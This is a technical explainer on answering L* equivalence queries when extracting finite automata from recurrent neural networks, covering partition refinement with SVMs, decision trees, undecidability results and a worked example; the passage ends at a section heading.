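# Answering L* equivalence queries by refining a partition of a recurrent network's hidden states

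## What an equivalence query asks of a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol it updates its hidden state, a vector of numbers that is its only record of what it has read. With a yes-or-no classifier on top, the network accepts or rejects every possible string. The rule it has learned is usually unclear, even when it makes no mistakes on its training and test data.

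Automaton extraction is the attempt to write that rule down as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states that a person can draw and a program can check. Researchers have worked on it since the early 1990s. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) applied L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. Running the network once is enough to answer a membership query. An equivalence query presents a complete automaton and asks whether it matches the network on every word. If it does not, the answer must include a word on which the two differ. Most of the paper is about how to answer equivalence queries, as is most of their extended version, published in 2022 under the same title.

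### Automata and recurrent acceptors

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite alphabet Σ, a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for every pair of state and symbol. To classify a word, the DFA starts in the initial state, follows δ symbol by symbol, and accepts the word if the last state is an accepting one. DFAs recognise exactly the regular languages.

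An automaton with four states can recognize the words over {0, 1} that never contain three 0s in a row. Three accepting states record whether the word read so far ends in zero, one or two 0s. The fourth state is rejecting, and the automaton enters it at the third consecutive 0 and never leaves.

No smaller DFA recognizes the example language. Two states are equivalent if every continuation leads to the same label from both, and a DFA whose states are all reachable is minimal exactly when no two of them are equivalent. In the example, the continuation 0 distinguishes "ends in one 0" from "ends in two 0s" because the automaton accepts if it reads another 0 from the first state but rejects if it does so from the second. Such a continuation is called a separating suffix, and any two different states of a minimal DFA have one. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State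 Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) restates the underlying theorem, which is due to Myhill and Nerode. Two words belong to the same class if every continuation gives both the same label. The language is regular exactly when the number of classes is finite, and its unique minimal DFA has one state per class.

A recurrent acceptor has much the same structure. Weiss and colleagues define it by an update function g, which maps the current state vector and the next symbol to the next state vector, a classifier f, which labels any state vector as accept or reject, and a start state h₀. The network labels a word by applying f to the vector it reaches from h₀ after the last symbol. In the oldest form, the Elman network, the update is g(h, x) = tanh(Wˣx + Wʰh + b), where x encodes the symbol and training sets Wˣ, Wʰ and b. Weiss and colleagues experimented on more elaborate designs, the GRU and the LSTM,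 but their method only needs to call g and f. They join an LSTM's two vectors end to end to form a single state, and do the same with the vectors of a network with several layers.

The network is therefore also a deterministic automaton, but its states are points in a space of perhaps hundreds of dimensions, and there is no obvious limit on how many it visits. Its language may not be regular, since some recurrent architectures can count.

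### The L* algorithm

In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) describes a learner that must produce a DFA for an unknown regular language by asking a teacher questions about it. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a given word belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a given DFA is correct. If it is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a word that the DFA and the language classify differently.

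L* records the answers to its membership queries in a table. The rows are prefixes, the columns are suffixes, and each entry is the label of the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with different rows must lead to different states, because some suffix gives them different labels. An adaptation of Angluin's pseudocode, *L\* Algorithm*, makes two checks before it proposes an automaton. The table must be closed, meaning that extending any prefix in the table by one symbol gives a row that already appears there, so every transition leads to a known state. It must also be consistent, meaning that prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to each. When a check fails, L* adds a row or a column. When both pass, the distinct rows become the states of the hypothesis, the DFA that L* submits in its next equivalence query. If the query returns a counterexample,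 L* adds all the counterexample's prefixes as rows and repeats the checks.

For the three-zeros language, the first table contains only the empty word, and the first hypothesis is a single state that accepts everything. If the teacher returns 000, L* adds rows for 0, 00 and 000. The consistency check then fails twice, which adds the suffixes 0 and 00.

| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by 0 | followed by 00 |
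|---|---|---|---|
| empty word | accept | accept | accept |
| 0 | accept | accept | reject |
| 00 | accept | reject | reject |
| 000 | reject | reject | reject |

The four rows all differ, so the second hypothesis has four states, and it is correct.

Weiss and colleagues rely on this procedure always producing a hypothesis that is a minimal DFA consistent with the answers so far. Not every version of L* does this. The variant in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of University of Oxford lecture notes, uses binary search to pick one new prefix and one new suffix from each counterexample. This saves queries, but the second hypothesis in the notes' worked example has two states when one would be enough, since it accepts no strings.

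If the minimal DFA has m states and the longest counterexample has n letters, the Oxford variant needs at most m equivalence queries, about m log n membership queries to process the counterexamples, and m²(1 + |Σ|) more to fill the table. These bounds assume that the language is regular and that the teacher answers correctly.

### What is known about deciding equivalence

A trained network is an ideal teacher for membership queries, since one run gives the label. Equivalence queries are much harder. Marzouk notes that the equivalence of two DFAs can be checked in polynomial time. It is enough to run both automata side by side and inspect the finitely many pairs of states they reach. If one of the two is a network instead, the search may keep reaching new states forever.

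How hard the question becomes depends on the arithmetic. Suppose first that the weights are rational numbers and the network computes with them exactly. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, start from a construction by Siegelmann and Sontag that simulates any Turing machine inside a recurrent network. The input alphabet has a single letter, a, and the simulation advances as the network reads. One designated neuron stays at 0 for ever if the machine never halts. If the machine halts after T steps, that neuron takes the value 1 at step T and is 0 at every other step. (In networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, x), the difference between two neurons does the same job.)

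Now let the classifier f accept whenever that value exceeds one half. If the machine never halts, the network rejects every word. If it halts after T steps, the network accepts exactly one word, the letter a repeated T times. An algorithm that could decide whether such a network is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything could therefore decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The network's language is regular in either case, so L* would learn it from a perfect teacher, but no algorithm can serve as that teacher for all such networks. Trying every word in order of length will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but there is no general way to confirm that there is none.

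The published theorems concern networks that assign probabilities to words. Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide whether two single-layer ReLU networks with rational weights define the same weighted language. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed that the problem remains undecidable when a probabilistic DFA replaces one of the networks. Even comparing the two only on words up to a given length is EXP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time.

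Marzouk and de la Higuera also listed as open whether an algorithm can decide equivalence between an ordinary DFA and a network's cut-point language, the set of words whose weight reaches some threshold. For ReLU networks, no algorithm can, because Chen and colleagues showed that no algorithm can tell whether any word exceeds a threshold, which amounts to deciding whether the cut-point language equals the language of a DFA that rejects everything. Marzouk and de la Higuera also left open what happens with sigmoid and tanh units, which GRUs and LSTMs use.

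Some papers call recurrent networks Turing-complete, while others equate them with finite automata. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) traces this conflict to different assumptions about arithmetic. Real hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the hidden units can take only finitely many values and the network is a finite-state machine. In principle, brute force can then decide whether the network is equivalent to a given DFA, but a network with 100 hidden units at 32 bits each has up to 2³²⁰⁰ states, far too many to enumerate.

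A shortcut that works for every network looks unlikely. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) studied the problem of deciding whether a given model accepts any word, which is again the comparison with the reject-everything DFA. Their models belong to a newer recurrent family with linear state updates. The problem is undecidable at arbitrary precision, even when the precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. With a constant number of bits and diagonal update matrices, it is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. Their upper bound on the length of the shortest accepted word is exponential in the size of the model.

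Weiss and colleagues called the equivalence problem for GRUs and LSTMs "likely to be intractable", though they did not claim a proof, and settled for an approximate answer. Testing random words would give one, but slowly when the network and the hypothesis nearly agree. They instead used a finite automaton in place of the network, with a construction taken from a 1996 paper.

### The abstraction of a network

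In *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) worked with small networks whose hidden units output values between 0 and 1. The states of a trained network tend to cluster, and they supposed that these clusters correspond to the states of the automaton the network has learned. To find the clusters, they divided the range of each of the N units into q equal intervals, which splits the state space into q^N boxes. This regular grid is one example of a partition, p, which is any rule that assigns every network state to one of finitely many cells.

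Given a partition, the extraction is a breadth-first search:

1. Put the start state h₀ in a queue. Its cell, p(h₀), is the initial state of the new automaton.
2. Take the next network state h from the queue. If the search has already expanded the cell p(h), discard h.
3. Otherwise let h stand for its whole cell. The cell accepts if f accepts h. For each symbol σ, compute g(h, σ), record a transition on σ from p(h) to the cell of g(h, σ), and add g(h, σ) to the queue.
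4. Stop when the queue is empty.

The search expands each cell at most once, so it always ends. It produces a DFA for any network and any partition, even a poor one. This DFA is the abstraction of the network under p.

Omlin and Giles illustrate the procedure with two hidden units and q = 3, which gives nine boxes. The start state lies in an accepting box. One of the two input symbols keeps the network in that box, and the other moves it to a second box, from which the search reaches two more. The search reaches six boxes in total, so the automaton omits the other three. A standard algorithm then merges equivalent states. The result accepts exactly the words without three consecutive 0s, so it must be the minimal DFA for that language, which has four states.

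Everything the abstraction records about a cell comes from the first network state the search expanded there. Suppose the words u and v both lead to that cell but leave the network in different states. The abstraction then gives u and v the same label, and does the same for any two words formed by adding the same suffix to each. That does no harm if the network also labels each such pair alike. But if the network accepts u followed by some suffix s and rejects v followed by s, the abstraction must be wrong about one of those two words.

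No step of the procedure would detect the error. It produces a valid DFA either way, and the only remedy is to pick another q and run it again. Omlin and Giles tried every q from 2 to 10 and recommended the smallest automaton that classified the whole training set correctly. That test compares the automaton with the training data, not with the network. In nearly all their tests, the chosen automata made fewer errors than the networks they came from. This is useful for recovering the grammar behind the data, but it means the automata do not match what the networks do.

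A larger q also refines the whole grid at once. If one box is too coarse in a network with 100 units, moving from q = 2 to q = 3 may correct this, but it raises the number of boxes from 2¹⁰⁰ to 3¹⁰⁰. Other researchers replaced the grid with clusters, which they found by running an algorithm such as k-means on a sample of network states. This gives far fewer cells, but as Weiss and colleagues point out, it still fixes the partition before extraction begins and cannot revise it.

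### Two guesses about one network

The 2018 proposal keeps the breadth-first search but drops the fixed partition. It starts with a single cell covering the entire state space and uses L* to find where that partition is too coarse. At every equivalence query, two finite automata might describe the network: the hypothesis, which L* has built from the labels of whole words, and the abstraction, which the search builds from sampled states. If both describe the network correctly, they must be equivalent, and a program can check this because both are finite.

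Suppose the hypothesis and the abstraction disagree on some word w. There are only two labels, so exactly one of the automata matches the network on w, and running the network on w once shows which. If the hypothesis is wrong, the method returns w to L* as a counterexample. If the abstraction is wrong, the partition has grouped network states that should be separate, so the method refines the partition and resumes the comparison. Later equivalence queries start from the refined partition.

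Every counterexample that L* receives in this way is genuine, because the network itself has classified the word. A "yes" answer is less certain, because, as Weiss and colleagues state, agreement between the hypothesis and the abstraction does not guarantee that either is equivalent to the network. Both can be wrong about the same words.

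## How the parallel search finds counterexamples

An equivalence query starts with the network, the hypothesis A that L* has just proposed, and the partition p left over from the previous query. Weiss and colleagues' search builds the abstraction cell by cell while following the same words through A, so it can stop at the first disagreement without building the rest of the abstraction.

The search relies on a fact about minimal automata. Suppose that A is minimal and that every state of another DFA, B, is reachable. The two are equivalent exactly when there is a map m from the states of B to the states of A such that:

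- m takes B's initial state to A's initial state.
- Every state q of B has the same label as m(q).
- Whenever B moves from q to r on a symbol σ, A moves from m(q) to m(r) on σ.

The first and third conditions determine m. If B reaches the state q on some word, m(q) must be the state that A reaches on the same word. So if two words lead to the same state of B but to different states of A, no such map exists, and the automata are not equivalent. Several states of B can still map to one state of A, because B need not be minimal.

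In an equivalence query B is the abstraction, and its states are cells. The search fills in m as it explores.

### The queue and the records

Each entry in the queue has three parts: a network state h, the word w that led to it, and the hypothesis state q that A reaches on w. The search also keeps three records for every cell it has reached:

- the cell's hypothesis state, meaning the state A was in when the search first reached the cell
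- the cell's visitors, which are all the network states the search has found there
- the word that led to each visitor

In the following description of one pass of the search, ε is the empty word, q₀ is A's initial state, δ is A's transition function, f is the network's classifier, and g is the network's update function.

1. Put (h₀, ε, q₀) in the queue and enter it in the records of the cell p(h₀).
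2. Take the next entry (h, w, q) from the queue. If the label f(h) differs from the label of q, there is a classification conflict. Return w as a counterexample.
3. If the search has already expanded the cell p(h), drop the entry and go back to step 2.
4. Otherwise expand the cell. For each symbol σ, compute h′ = g(h, σ) and q′ = δ(q, σ), and look up the cell of h′. If that cell already has a hypothesis state other than q′, there is a partition conflict, which needs the further tests described below. If not, record q′ as the cell's hypothesis state (if it has none yet), add h′ and the word wσ to its visitors, and put (h′, wσ, q′) in the queue.
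5. If the queue is empty, accept the hypothesis.

Without the hypothesis states, this is the procedure of Omlin and Giles, which does not use network states that land in an expanded cell. Here the search checks such a state twice before dropping it. Step 4 compares hypothesis states when the network state arrives, and step 2 compares labels when it leaves the queue. These repeat visits matter because a partition conflict can occur only when the search reaches a cell for at least the second time.

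A pass expands each cell at most once, so with k cells and |Σ| symbols it handles at most 1 + k|Σ| entries. If the pass ends without a conflict, the recorded hypothesis states form a map m that meets all three conditions, so A and the abstraction are equivalent.

### Classification conflicts

In a classification conflict, the network and the hypothesis classify the same word differently. That word is a counterexample, so the search returns it without further tests.

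Weiss and colleagues also define an "abstract" version of this conflict, in which an accepting cell is paired with a rejecting hypothesis state, or the reverse. The search doesn't need to check for this separately, because a cell takes its label from the first network state that the search expands there, and the search has already compared that label with the hypothesis in step 2.

Step 2 can find errors that no comparison of the two finite automata would reveal. Suppose a cell is accepting because f accepts the first network state expanded there, and a later word leads to a state in the same cell that f rejects. The abstraction still accepts that word. If A accepts it too, the two automata agree and are both wrong. The search finds the error because it uses the label of the network state rather than the label of the cell.

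A one-state hypothesis can only produce classification conflicts. L*'s first hypothesis for the three-zeros language was a single state that accepts everything. If the partition is fine enough, the search follows 0, 00 and 000, finds that the network rejects 000, and returns it as a counterexample. If the partition has just one cell, the search checks the empty word, 0 and 1, finds no conflict, and accepts the hypothesis. Restarting would not help, because a one-state hypothesis can never cause the partition conflict needed to refine the partition. To prevent this premature acceptance, Weiss and colleagues supply one word that the network accepts and one that it rejects, and check both at the start of every query.

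### Partition conflicts

A partition conflict, which the 2018 paper calls a clustering conflict, occurs when the search reaches a cell with the word w₁ and later reaches the same cell with w₂, but the two words take A to different states, q₁ and q₂. The abstraction and the hypothesis cannot be equivalent, because the abstraction sends both words to the same state and the hypothesis does not. It is still unclear which of them is wrong.

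Because A is minimal, no two of its states are equivalent, so A accepts some separating suffix s from one of q₁ and q₂ and rejects it from the other. The program finds s by breadth-first search inside A. It compares the labels of q₁ and q₂, then the labels of each pair of states that A reaches from them after one more symbol, and so on until the two labels differ.

This search takes little computation because A is finite. If A has m states, there are at most m(m − 1)/2 pairs to inspect, and the shortest suffix that separates a pair has at most m − 2 letters. The length bound follows from grouping together states that no suffix of up to k letters separates. With k = 0 there are two groups, accepting and rejecting. Each increase in k must divide at least one group until every state is alone, which takes at most m − 2 increases.

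The step could fail if the hypothesis were not minimal, because no suffix separates two equivalent states. The Oxford variant of L* does not always produce minimal hypotheses, so anyone using it would first have to minimise each one with a standard algorithm.

By the choice of s, A gives different labels to w₁·s and w₂·s, where w·s is the word w followed by s. The abstraction gives them the same label, because w₁ and w₂ lead to the same cell. The two automata therefore disagree on at least one of these words, so at least one automaton is wrong about the network.

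The program now runs the network on both words. The network may do something that the abstraction cannot. After w₁ and w₂ it is in two states, h₁ and h₂, which share a cell but are usually different vectors, and reading s may take them to different labels. Suppose, for definiteness, that A accepts w₁·s and rejects w₂·s. There are four possible results:

| Network on w₁·s | Network on w₂·s | What follows |
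|---|---|---|
| accept | reject | A is right about both words, so the cell is too coarse: split it |
| accept | accept | w₂·s is a counterexample |
| reject | reject | w₁·s is a counterexample |
| reject | accept | both words are counterexamples: return the shorter |

So every partition conflict leads to either a counterexample or a split. In the last row of the table, the cell is also too coarse, since the network treats the two words differently, but the method returns a counterexample and leaves the cell unsplit for now. Weiss and colleagues put counterexamples first because, if time runs out, they return the latest hypothesis, not the abstraction.

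Many earlier words may have reached a cell by the time w₂ arrives. All of them arrived without a conflict, so A was in q₁ after each one, and the same suffix s distinguishes w₂ from all of them. The program therefore runs the network on w₂·s and on each earlier word followed by s. If A and the network disagree on any of these extended words, that word is a counterexample. If they agree on all of them, the network gives w₂·s one label and all the others the opposite label. Ideally, a single split then separates h₂ from the hidden states of all the earlier words. In practice, Weiss and colleagues accept a split that separates it from only some of them and leave the rest to later conflicts.

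After a split, the search restarts from h₀, because states it has visited may now belong to other cells. Often, though, h₂ is the only visited state that changes cells. Restarting would then repeat the same steps up to the conflict, so the implementation instead assigns h₂ to its new cell and continues. The query runs until it finds a counterexample, accepts the hypothesis, or reaches a preset limit on time or on the number of cells.

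### Why every counterexample is real

R(w) is the network's label for a word w, and A(w) is the hypothesis's label. A counterexample is a word w with R(w) ≠ A(w). The program directly checks the words supplied in advance. Apart from these, the search can return a word in only two situations.

In every queue entry (h, w, q), h is the network's state after w and q is A's state after w. This holds for the first entry, (h₀, ε, q₀), by definition. If it holds for an entry, it also holds for the entries that step 4 makes from it, because g(h, σ) is the network's state after wσ and δ(q, σ) is A's. By induction, it holds for the whole queue. Step 2 therefore compares the labels R(w) and A(w), so a classification conflict means that w is a counterexample.

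At a partition conflict, the program returns w·s only after running the network on it and finding that R(w·s) ≠ A(w·s), so w·s is a counterexample.

Neither argument depends on the partition. The partition determines which words the search tries, but the search checks each word against the network's own label. A bad partition can therefore make the search miss counterexamples but never return a false one.

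A similar argument covers splits. The program splits a cell only when A is right about both words, which gives

R(w₁·s) = A(w₁·s) ≠ A(w₂·s) = R(w₂·s).

The network gives w₁s and w₂s different labels, so any automaton that matches the network must send w₁ and w₂ to different states. If h₁ and h₂ were the same vector, the network would give the same label after reading s from each, so they must differ and the split can always separate them.

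Weiss and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the method "yields no false negatives", meaning that it never rejects a correct hypothesis and never makes an unnecessary split.

**Property 1.** Concrete input to the network justifies every separate state of the final automaton.

**Property 2.** Concrete input to the network justifies every refinement of the partition.

The second property is the result just proved, with w₁·s and w₂·s as the concrete input. It matters because the search for counterexamples runs on the abstraction, and a partition with many unnecessary cells could make the search too slow to use.

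The first property also depends on L*. L* fills its table with the network's own labels and separates two hypothesis states only if their rows differ. So for any two states there are prefixes u and v and a suffix e such that the network labels ue and ve differently, and no automaton that matches the network can reach the same state on u and v. If the network's language is regular, the hypothesis therefore never has more states than the minimal DFA for that language. This holds for every hypothesis, including the one the method returns when it runs out of time.

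Methods with a fixed partition offer no such assurance. A badly placed cell boundary can add states to the extracted automaton that correspond to nothing in the network's language, and minimising the automaton afterwards does not always remove them. With L*, a large automaton shows that the network's behaviour is complicated. That behaviour may still be far from what the network's designers intended, because "justified" here refers only to what the network does. Property 2 is similarly limited. It guarantees that two particular network states had to be separated, but not that the new boundary puts all the other states on the correct side.

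### Why short counterexamples are better

Any real counterexample lets L* make progress, but Weiss and colleagues found in their experiments that long ones often made the hypothesis "blow up, without generalizing well". When the implementation has several candidate words, it therefore checks them from shortest to longest and returns the first real counterexample.

A possible reason is that Angluin's version of L* adds every prefix of the counterexample to the table as a row, so a word of 50 letters can add 50 rows. Each new row, along with its one-letter extensions, needs a label for every suffix in the table. A trained network often has small irregularities on long words, and more of these irregularities become separate states as the table gains long prefixes. Property 1 still holds for such states, but they may reveal little about how the network treats other words.

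The breadth-first order also favours short words, because the search reaches each cell by the shortest path the current abstraction allows. Neither measure guarantees finding the shortest counterexample. The implementation picks the shortest of those it has found, and in the following example it can miss a counterexample only three letters long.

### A worked example

Consider an invented network small enough to run by hand. Its alphabet has one letter, a, and its hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1. The update function g takes 0 to 1, 1 to 0.7, and 0.7 to 0, and is linear between those points:

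- g(h) = 1 − h/0.7 for h from 0 to 0.7
- g(h) = (7/3)(h − 0.7) for h from 0.7 to 1

The network's hidden state h starts at 0, and the network accepts if h < 0.3. Each a moves h to the next value in the cycle 0, 1, 0.7, so the network accepts exactly the words whose length is divisible by 3. The minimal DFA for this language has three states in a cycle.

L* begins with the empty word, which the network accepts, and the word a, which it rejects. These need two different states. The network also rejects aa, so L* sends a second a back to the rejecting state. The first hypothesis therefore has an accepting state, "empty", and a rejecting state, "non-empty", which it never leaves, so it accepts only the empty word.

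The partition starts as one cell that covers every number. The search pairs network state 0 with the hypothesis state "empty" in that cell, finds that their labels match, and expands the cell. Reading a takes the network to state 1 and the hypothesis A to "non-empty". State 1 lies in the same cell, which is already paired with "empty", so the search has found its first partition conflict, with w₁ = ε and w₂ = a.

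The two hypothesis states already have different labels, so the separating suffix is the empty word, and the words to test are ε and a. The network accepts ε and rejects a, as A does. The hypothesis is right about both words, so the method splits the cell between the network states 0 and 1. We place the boundary halfway, at 0.5, and call the two cells "low" and "high". Only the network state 1 moves to a new cell, so in this case the implementation could continue without restarting.

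**The wrong acceptance.** With two cells, the whole pass has three entries:

| Word | Network state | Cell | Hypothesis state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | low | empty | labels match; expand low |
| a | 1 | high | non-empty | labels match; expand high |
| aa | 0.7 | high | non-empty | labels match; high already expanded, so drop the entry |

The queue is now empty, so the search accepts the hypothesis. The abstraction has an accepting state, "low", that leads to a rejecting state, "high", which loops back to itself. The hypothesis is the same automaton, and both wrongly reject aaa, aaaaaa and every longer string of a's whose length is a multiple of three.

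The search was one step short of finding the error. It computed the transition out of "high" from the network state 1 and dropped the network state 0.7 without computing g(0.7) = 0. The network behaves differently from these two states, although both are in the "high" cell. A does not distinguish a from aa either, so the search found no conflict.

**A finer partition.** Suppose that the partition had contained another boundary at 0.85 from the start, which gives the cells "low" (below 0.5), "middle" (0.5 to 0.85) and "high" (above 0.85). Against the same hypothesis, the search now goes further:

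| Word | Network state | Cell | Hypothesis state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | low | empty | labels match; expand low |
| a | 1 | high | non-empty | labels match; expand high |
| aa | 0.7 | middle | non-empty | labels match; expand middle |
| aaa | 0 | low | non-empty | partition conflict, since low has the state "empty" |

The cells "high" and "middle" share a hypothesis state, which is allowed. The conflict is between w₁ = ε and w₂ = aaa. The separating suffix is again empty, so the program runs the network on ε and on aaa. The network accepts both, but A rejects aaa, so the search returns aaa as a counterexample.

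No partition could have prevented this conflict, because the network is in exactly the same state after ε and after aaa. Whenever two words in a partition conflict lead to the same vector, the network must give them the same label after any suffix. A gives them different labels after s, so it must be wrong about one of them.

**The second hypothesis.** Suppose the partition again has two cells, but L* receives aaa from a random test instead. Weiss and colleagues explain that if no labelled words are available in advance, the program can test random words, such as 100 words of up to 100 letters, before it accepts a hypothesis.

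L* adds the rows a, aa and aaa. The rows for a and aa are equal at first, since the network rejects both words. They differ after one more a, because the network rejects aa and accepts aaa, so the consistency check adds the suffix a:

| Prefix | followed by nothing | followed by a |
|---|---|---|
| empty word | accept | reject |
| a | reject | reject |
| aa | reject | accept |
| aaa | accept | reject |

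The first and last rows are equal, which leaves three states. We call them "remainder 0", "remainder 1" and "remainder 2", after the remainder when the word's length is divided by 3. The resulting automaton is correct.

**The second conflict.** The next query starts from the partition the last one left, with the cells "low" and "high". The search gives "low" the state "remainder 0" and "high" the state "remainder 1". It then goes from the network state 1 to 0.7, which is also in "high", while A moves to "remainder 2". This is a partition conflict with w₁ = a and w₂ = aa.

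The hypothesis states "remainder 1" and "remainder 2" both reject, so the empty suffix does not separate them. One more a takes "remainder 1" to "remainder 2", which rejects, and "remainder 2" to "remainder 0", which accepts. The separating suffix is therefore a, and a three-state automaton never needs a longer one. The words to test are aa and aaa. The network and A both reject aa and accept aaa. The method splits "high" at 0.85, halfway between 0.7 and 1.

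The search now uses the three cells from the finer partition above. It places the network state 0.7 in the new cell, "middle", pairs that cell with the hypothesis state "remainder 2", and expands it. This leads to the network state 0 in "low", with A in "remainder 0", which causes no conflict because "low" is already paired with "remainder 0". The labels match, the search has already expanded "low", and the queue is empty, so the search accepts the hypothesis, this time correctly.

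The network states 1 and 0.7 shared a cell in both queries, but the search detected this problem only in the second. In the first query, the hypothesis and the partition both treated a and aa alike. In the second, L* had a hypothesis that distinguished a from aa, so the search could detect that the cell did not. A better hypothesis thus leads to a better partition. The three-cell search showed the reverse effect, as a finer partition led to a counterexample to the first hypothesis.

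### Where the printed pseudocode differs

The steps given earlier follow the text of the papers. Weiss and colleagues' pseudocode differs from that text in ways that break the guarantees. Weiss's doctoral thesis, *Neural Sequence Models* (2022), reprints the pseudocode with the same differences.

The most serious discrepancy between the text and the pseudocode concerns which hypothesis state the search compares with a network state. According to the text, a cell keeps the hypothesis state from its first visit, and any later visit with a different one is a conflict. The pseudocode checks for a conflict only if the search has already expanded the cell. Until then, each new visit overwrites the cell's hypothesis state. The queue also holds only network states, so when the search takes a network state from the queue, it has to look up the hypothesis state stored for that state's cell. By then,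 the stored hypothesis state may come from a different word than the network state does.

The result can be a false counterexample. For example, with an alphabet of two letters, a and b, the network and A might both accept the word a and reject the word b, while both words lead to the same new cell. The hypothesis state for b replaces the one for a. When the network state for a leaves the queue, the pseudocode compares its label (accept) with the label of the hypothesis state for b (reject) and returns a as a counterexample. L* already has the correct label for a, so it may propose the same automaton and receive the same word again.

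Under the rule in the text, b causes a partition conflict when it arrives. The tests show that A is right about both words, so the method splits the cell. The worked example could not have revealed this problem because its alphabet has only one letter. The queue therefore never holds more than one entry, and nothing can overwrite a cell's hypothesis state before the search uses it.

The worked example reveals another difference at partition conflicts, where the pseudocode tests the words of the earlier visitors followed by s but never tests w₂·s. In the search with three cells, it would run the network on ε, find that A is right, and try to split the cell without testing aaa. The split would be impossible because the new arrival and the only earlier visitor are both the number 0. More generally, if A is right about w₁·s and wrong about w₂·s, the network gives the two words the same label.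 The pseudocode would then miss the counterexample w₂·s and split the cell without the evidence that Property 2 promises.

The pseudocode also stores only one word for each network state, and a second word that leads to the same vector replaces the first. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge this in both papers. In the 2018 paper they suggest keeping a list of words, and in the extended version they say that a real network is too unlikely to return to exactly the same vector for this to matter. The invented network returns to 0 after every third letter, so there the search needs to keep both words. The steps given earlier avoid all these problems. A cell keeps its first hypothesis state, and the search compares every later arrival with that state, even before expanding the cell. Each queue entry carries its own word and hypothesis state, each visit adds its word to the cell's records, and the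 tests at a partition conflict include w₂·s.

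## How a cell of the partition is split

When the tests at a partition conflict show that the hypothesis is right, the program must separate the newly arrived network state h₂ from the set H of states that reached the same cell earlier. The boundary it chooses also determines the cell of every state the search has not yet visited.

### What a refinement must do

Weiss and colleagues set two requirements for the new partition, p′:

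1. p′(h₂) ≠ p′(h₁) for every h₁ in H.
2. If p(a) ≠ p(b) for any two network states a and b, then p′(a) ≠ p′(b).

The first requirement removes the conflict. The second prevents a refinement from merging cells that are already separate, because a merge could undo a split that was based on concrete words and bring back an old conflict.

In practice, Weiss and colleagues relax the first requirement, so a split only has to separate h₂ from at least one state in H. Each split then separates h₂ from at least one more state in H, so removing the conflict takes at most as many splits as H has states.

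Weiss and colleagues wanted the split to place h₂ in a region large enough to include similar states but not neighbours that behave differently. A boundary drawn tightly around h₂ would meet the first requirement, but a slightly different state that behaves just like h₂ would then fall outside it and cause a new conflict.

### The support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of points, draws this region. One group is h₂ alone and the other is H.

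In its simplest form, an SVM separates the groups with a straight line, or with a flat surface if there are more than two dimensions. Usually many lines could separate the groups, and the SVM picks the one that is as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. The gap between the line and these points is called the margin. A wide margin leaves room around h₂ for states the search has not yet reached.

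A straight line cannot cut out a point that has others all around it. For this the SVM needs a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. The SVM works with these similarities in place of the coordinates, which allows the boundary to curve. Weiss and colleagues chose the Gaussian kernel, also known as the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²)

It equals 1 when x and y coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The trained classifier is a weighted sum of similarities:

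F(x) = a·k(h₂, x) − Σ aᵢ·k(hᵢ, x) + b

The sum runs over the states hᵢ in H. Training determines the constant b and the nonnegative weights a and aᵢ. A network state x is on h₂'s side if F(x) is positive.

The user must choose two numbers, γ and C. According to scikit-learn's *RBF SVM parameters*, a low γ lets each training point influence the boundary from far away. Weiss and colleagues set γ to 1/n for states with n coordinates. The exponent is then minus the average squared difference per coordinate, so the setting adapts to vectors of any length. In a GRU, every coordinate lies between −1 and 1, so the average is at most 4 and no similarity is below e⁻⁴, or about 0.02.

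C is an upper limit on the weights. With a higher C, the SVM puts more points on the correct side, but the margin may be narrower. Weiss and colleagues set C to 10⁴ to encourage perfect splits, compared with scikit-learn's default of 1.

They also state that the SVM always separates h₂ from at least one earlier visitor, but this is not quite guaranteed. Without a limit on the weights, a Gaussian kernel can separate any finite set of distinct points, but with a limit it may fail when the points are very close together. Suppose states have a single coordinate, so that γ = 1, and h₂ = 0 lies between two earlier visitors at −0.05 and 0.05. Separating h₂ with a full margin would take a weight of about 107,000. With the weight limited to 10,000, F is about −0.81 at h₂ and −1 at both visitors, so all three points are on the same side and the cell is not divided. Such cases are probably rare, because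 a network seldom treats a state differently from close neighbours on both sides of it. A program can detect them by checking F(h₂) after training.

### The decision tree

A decision tree stores the partition. Each internal node holds one trained SVM, and each leaf is a cell. To find the cell of a network state, the program starts at the root and evaluates each node's SVM on the state, following the matching branch until it reaches a leaf.

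A split replaces one leaf with a node that has two new leaves. This adds exactly one cell and leaves the others unchanged, so the tree meets the second requirement. The first refinement of an extraction is an exception, because it cuts the whole space along several dimensions at once. A tree built only from single splits has k − 1 SVMs for k cells, regardless of the network's size.

### When the search need not restart

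The search can skip the restart after a split if no visited state other than h₂ has changed cells. Since a split affects only one cell, the program needs to check only the states in H. If they are all still in the same cell, that cell keeps the old cell's records. The program then records h₂'s hypothesis state for the new cell and adds h₂ to the queue.

The shortcut therefore works exactly when the split fully meets the first requirement. If the boundary divides H, some states that reached the old cell earlier are now in a different cell from the state the search expanded. The search may have dropped one of these states because its old cell needed no further expansion, but its new cell does, so the search has to restart.

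### A flat boundary instead of an SVM

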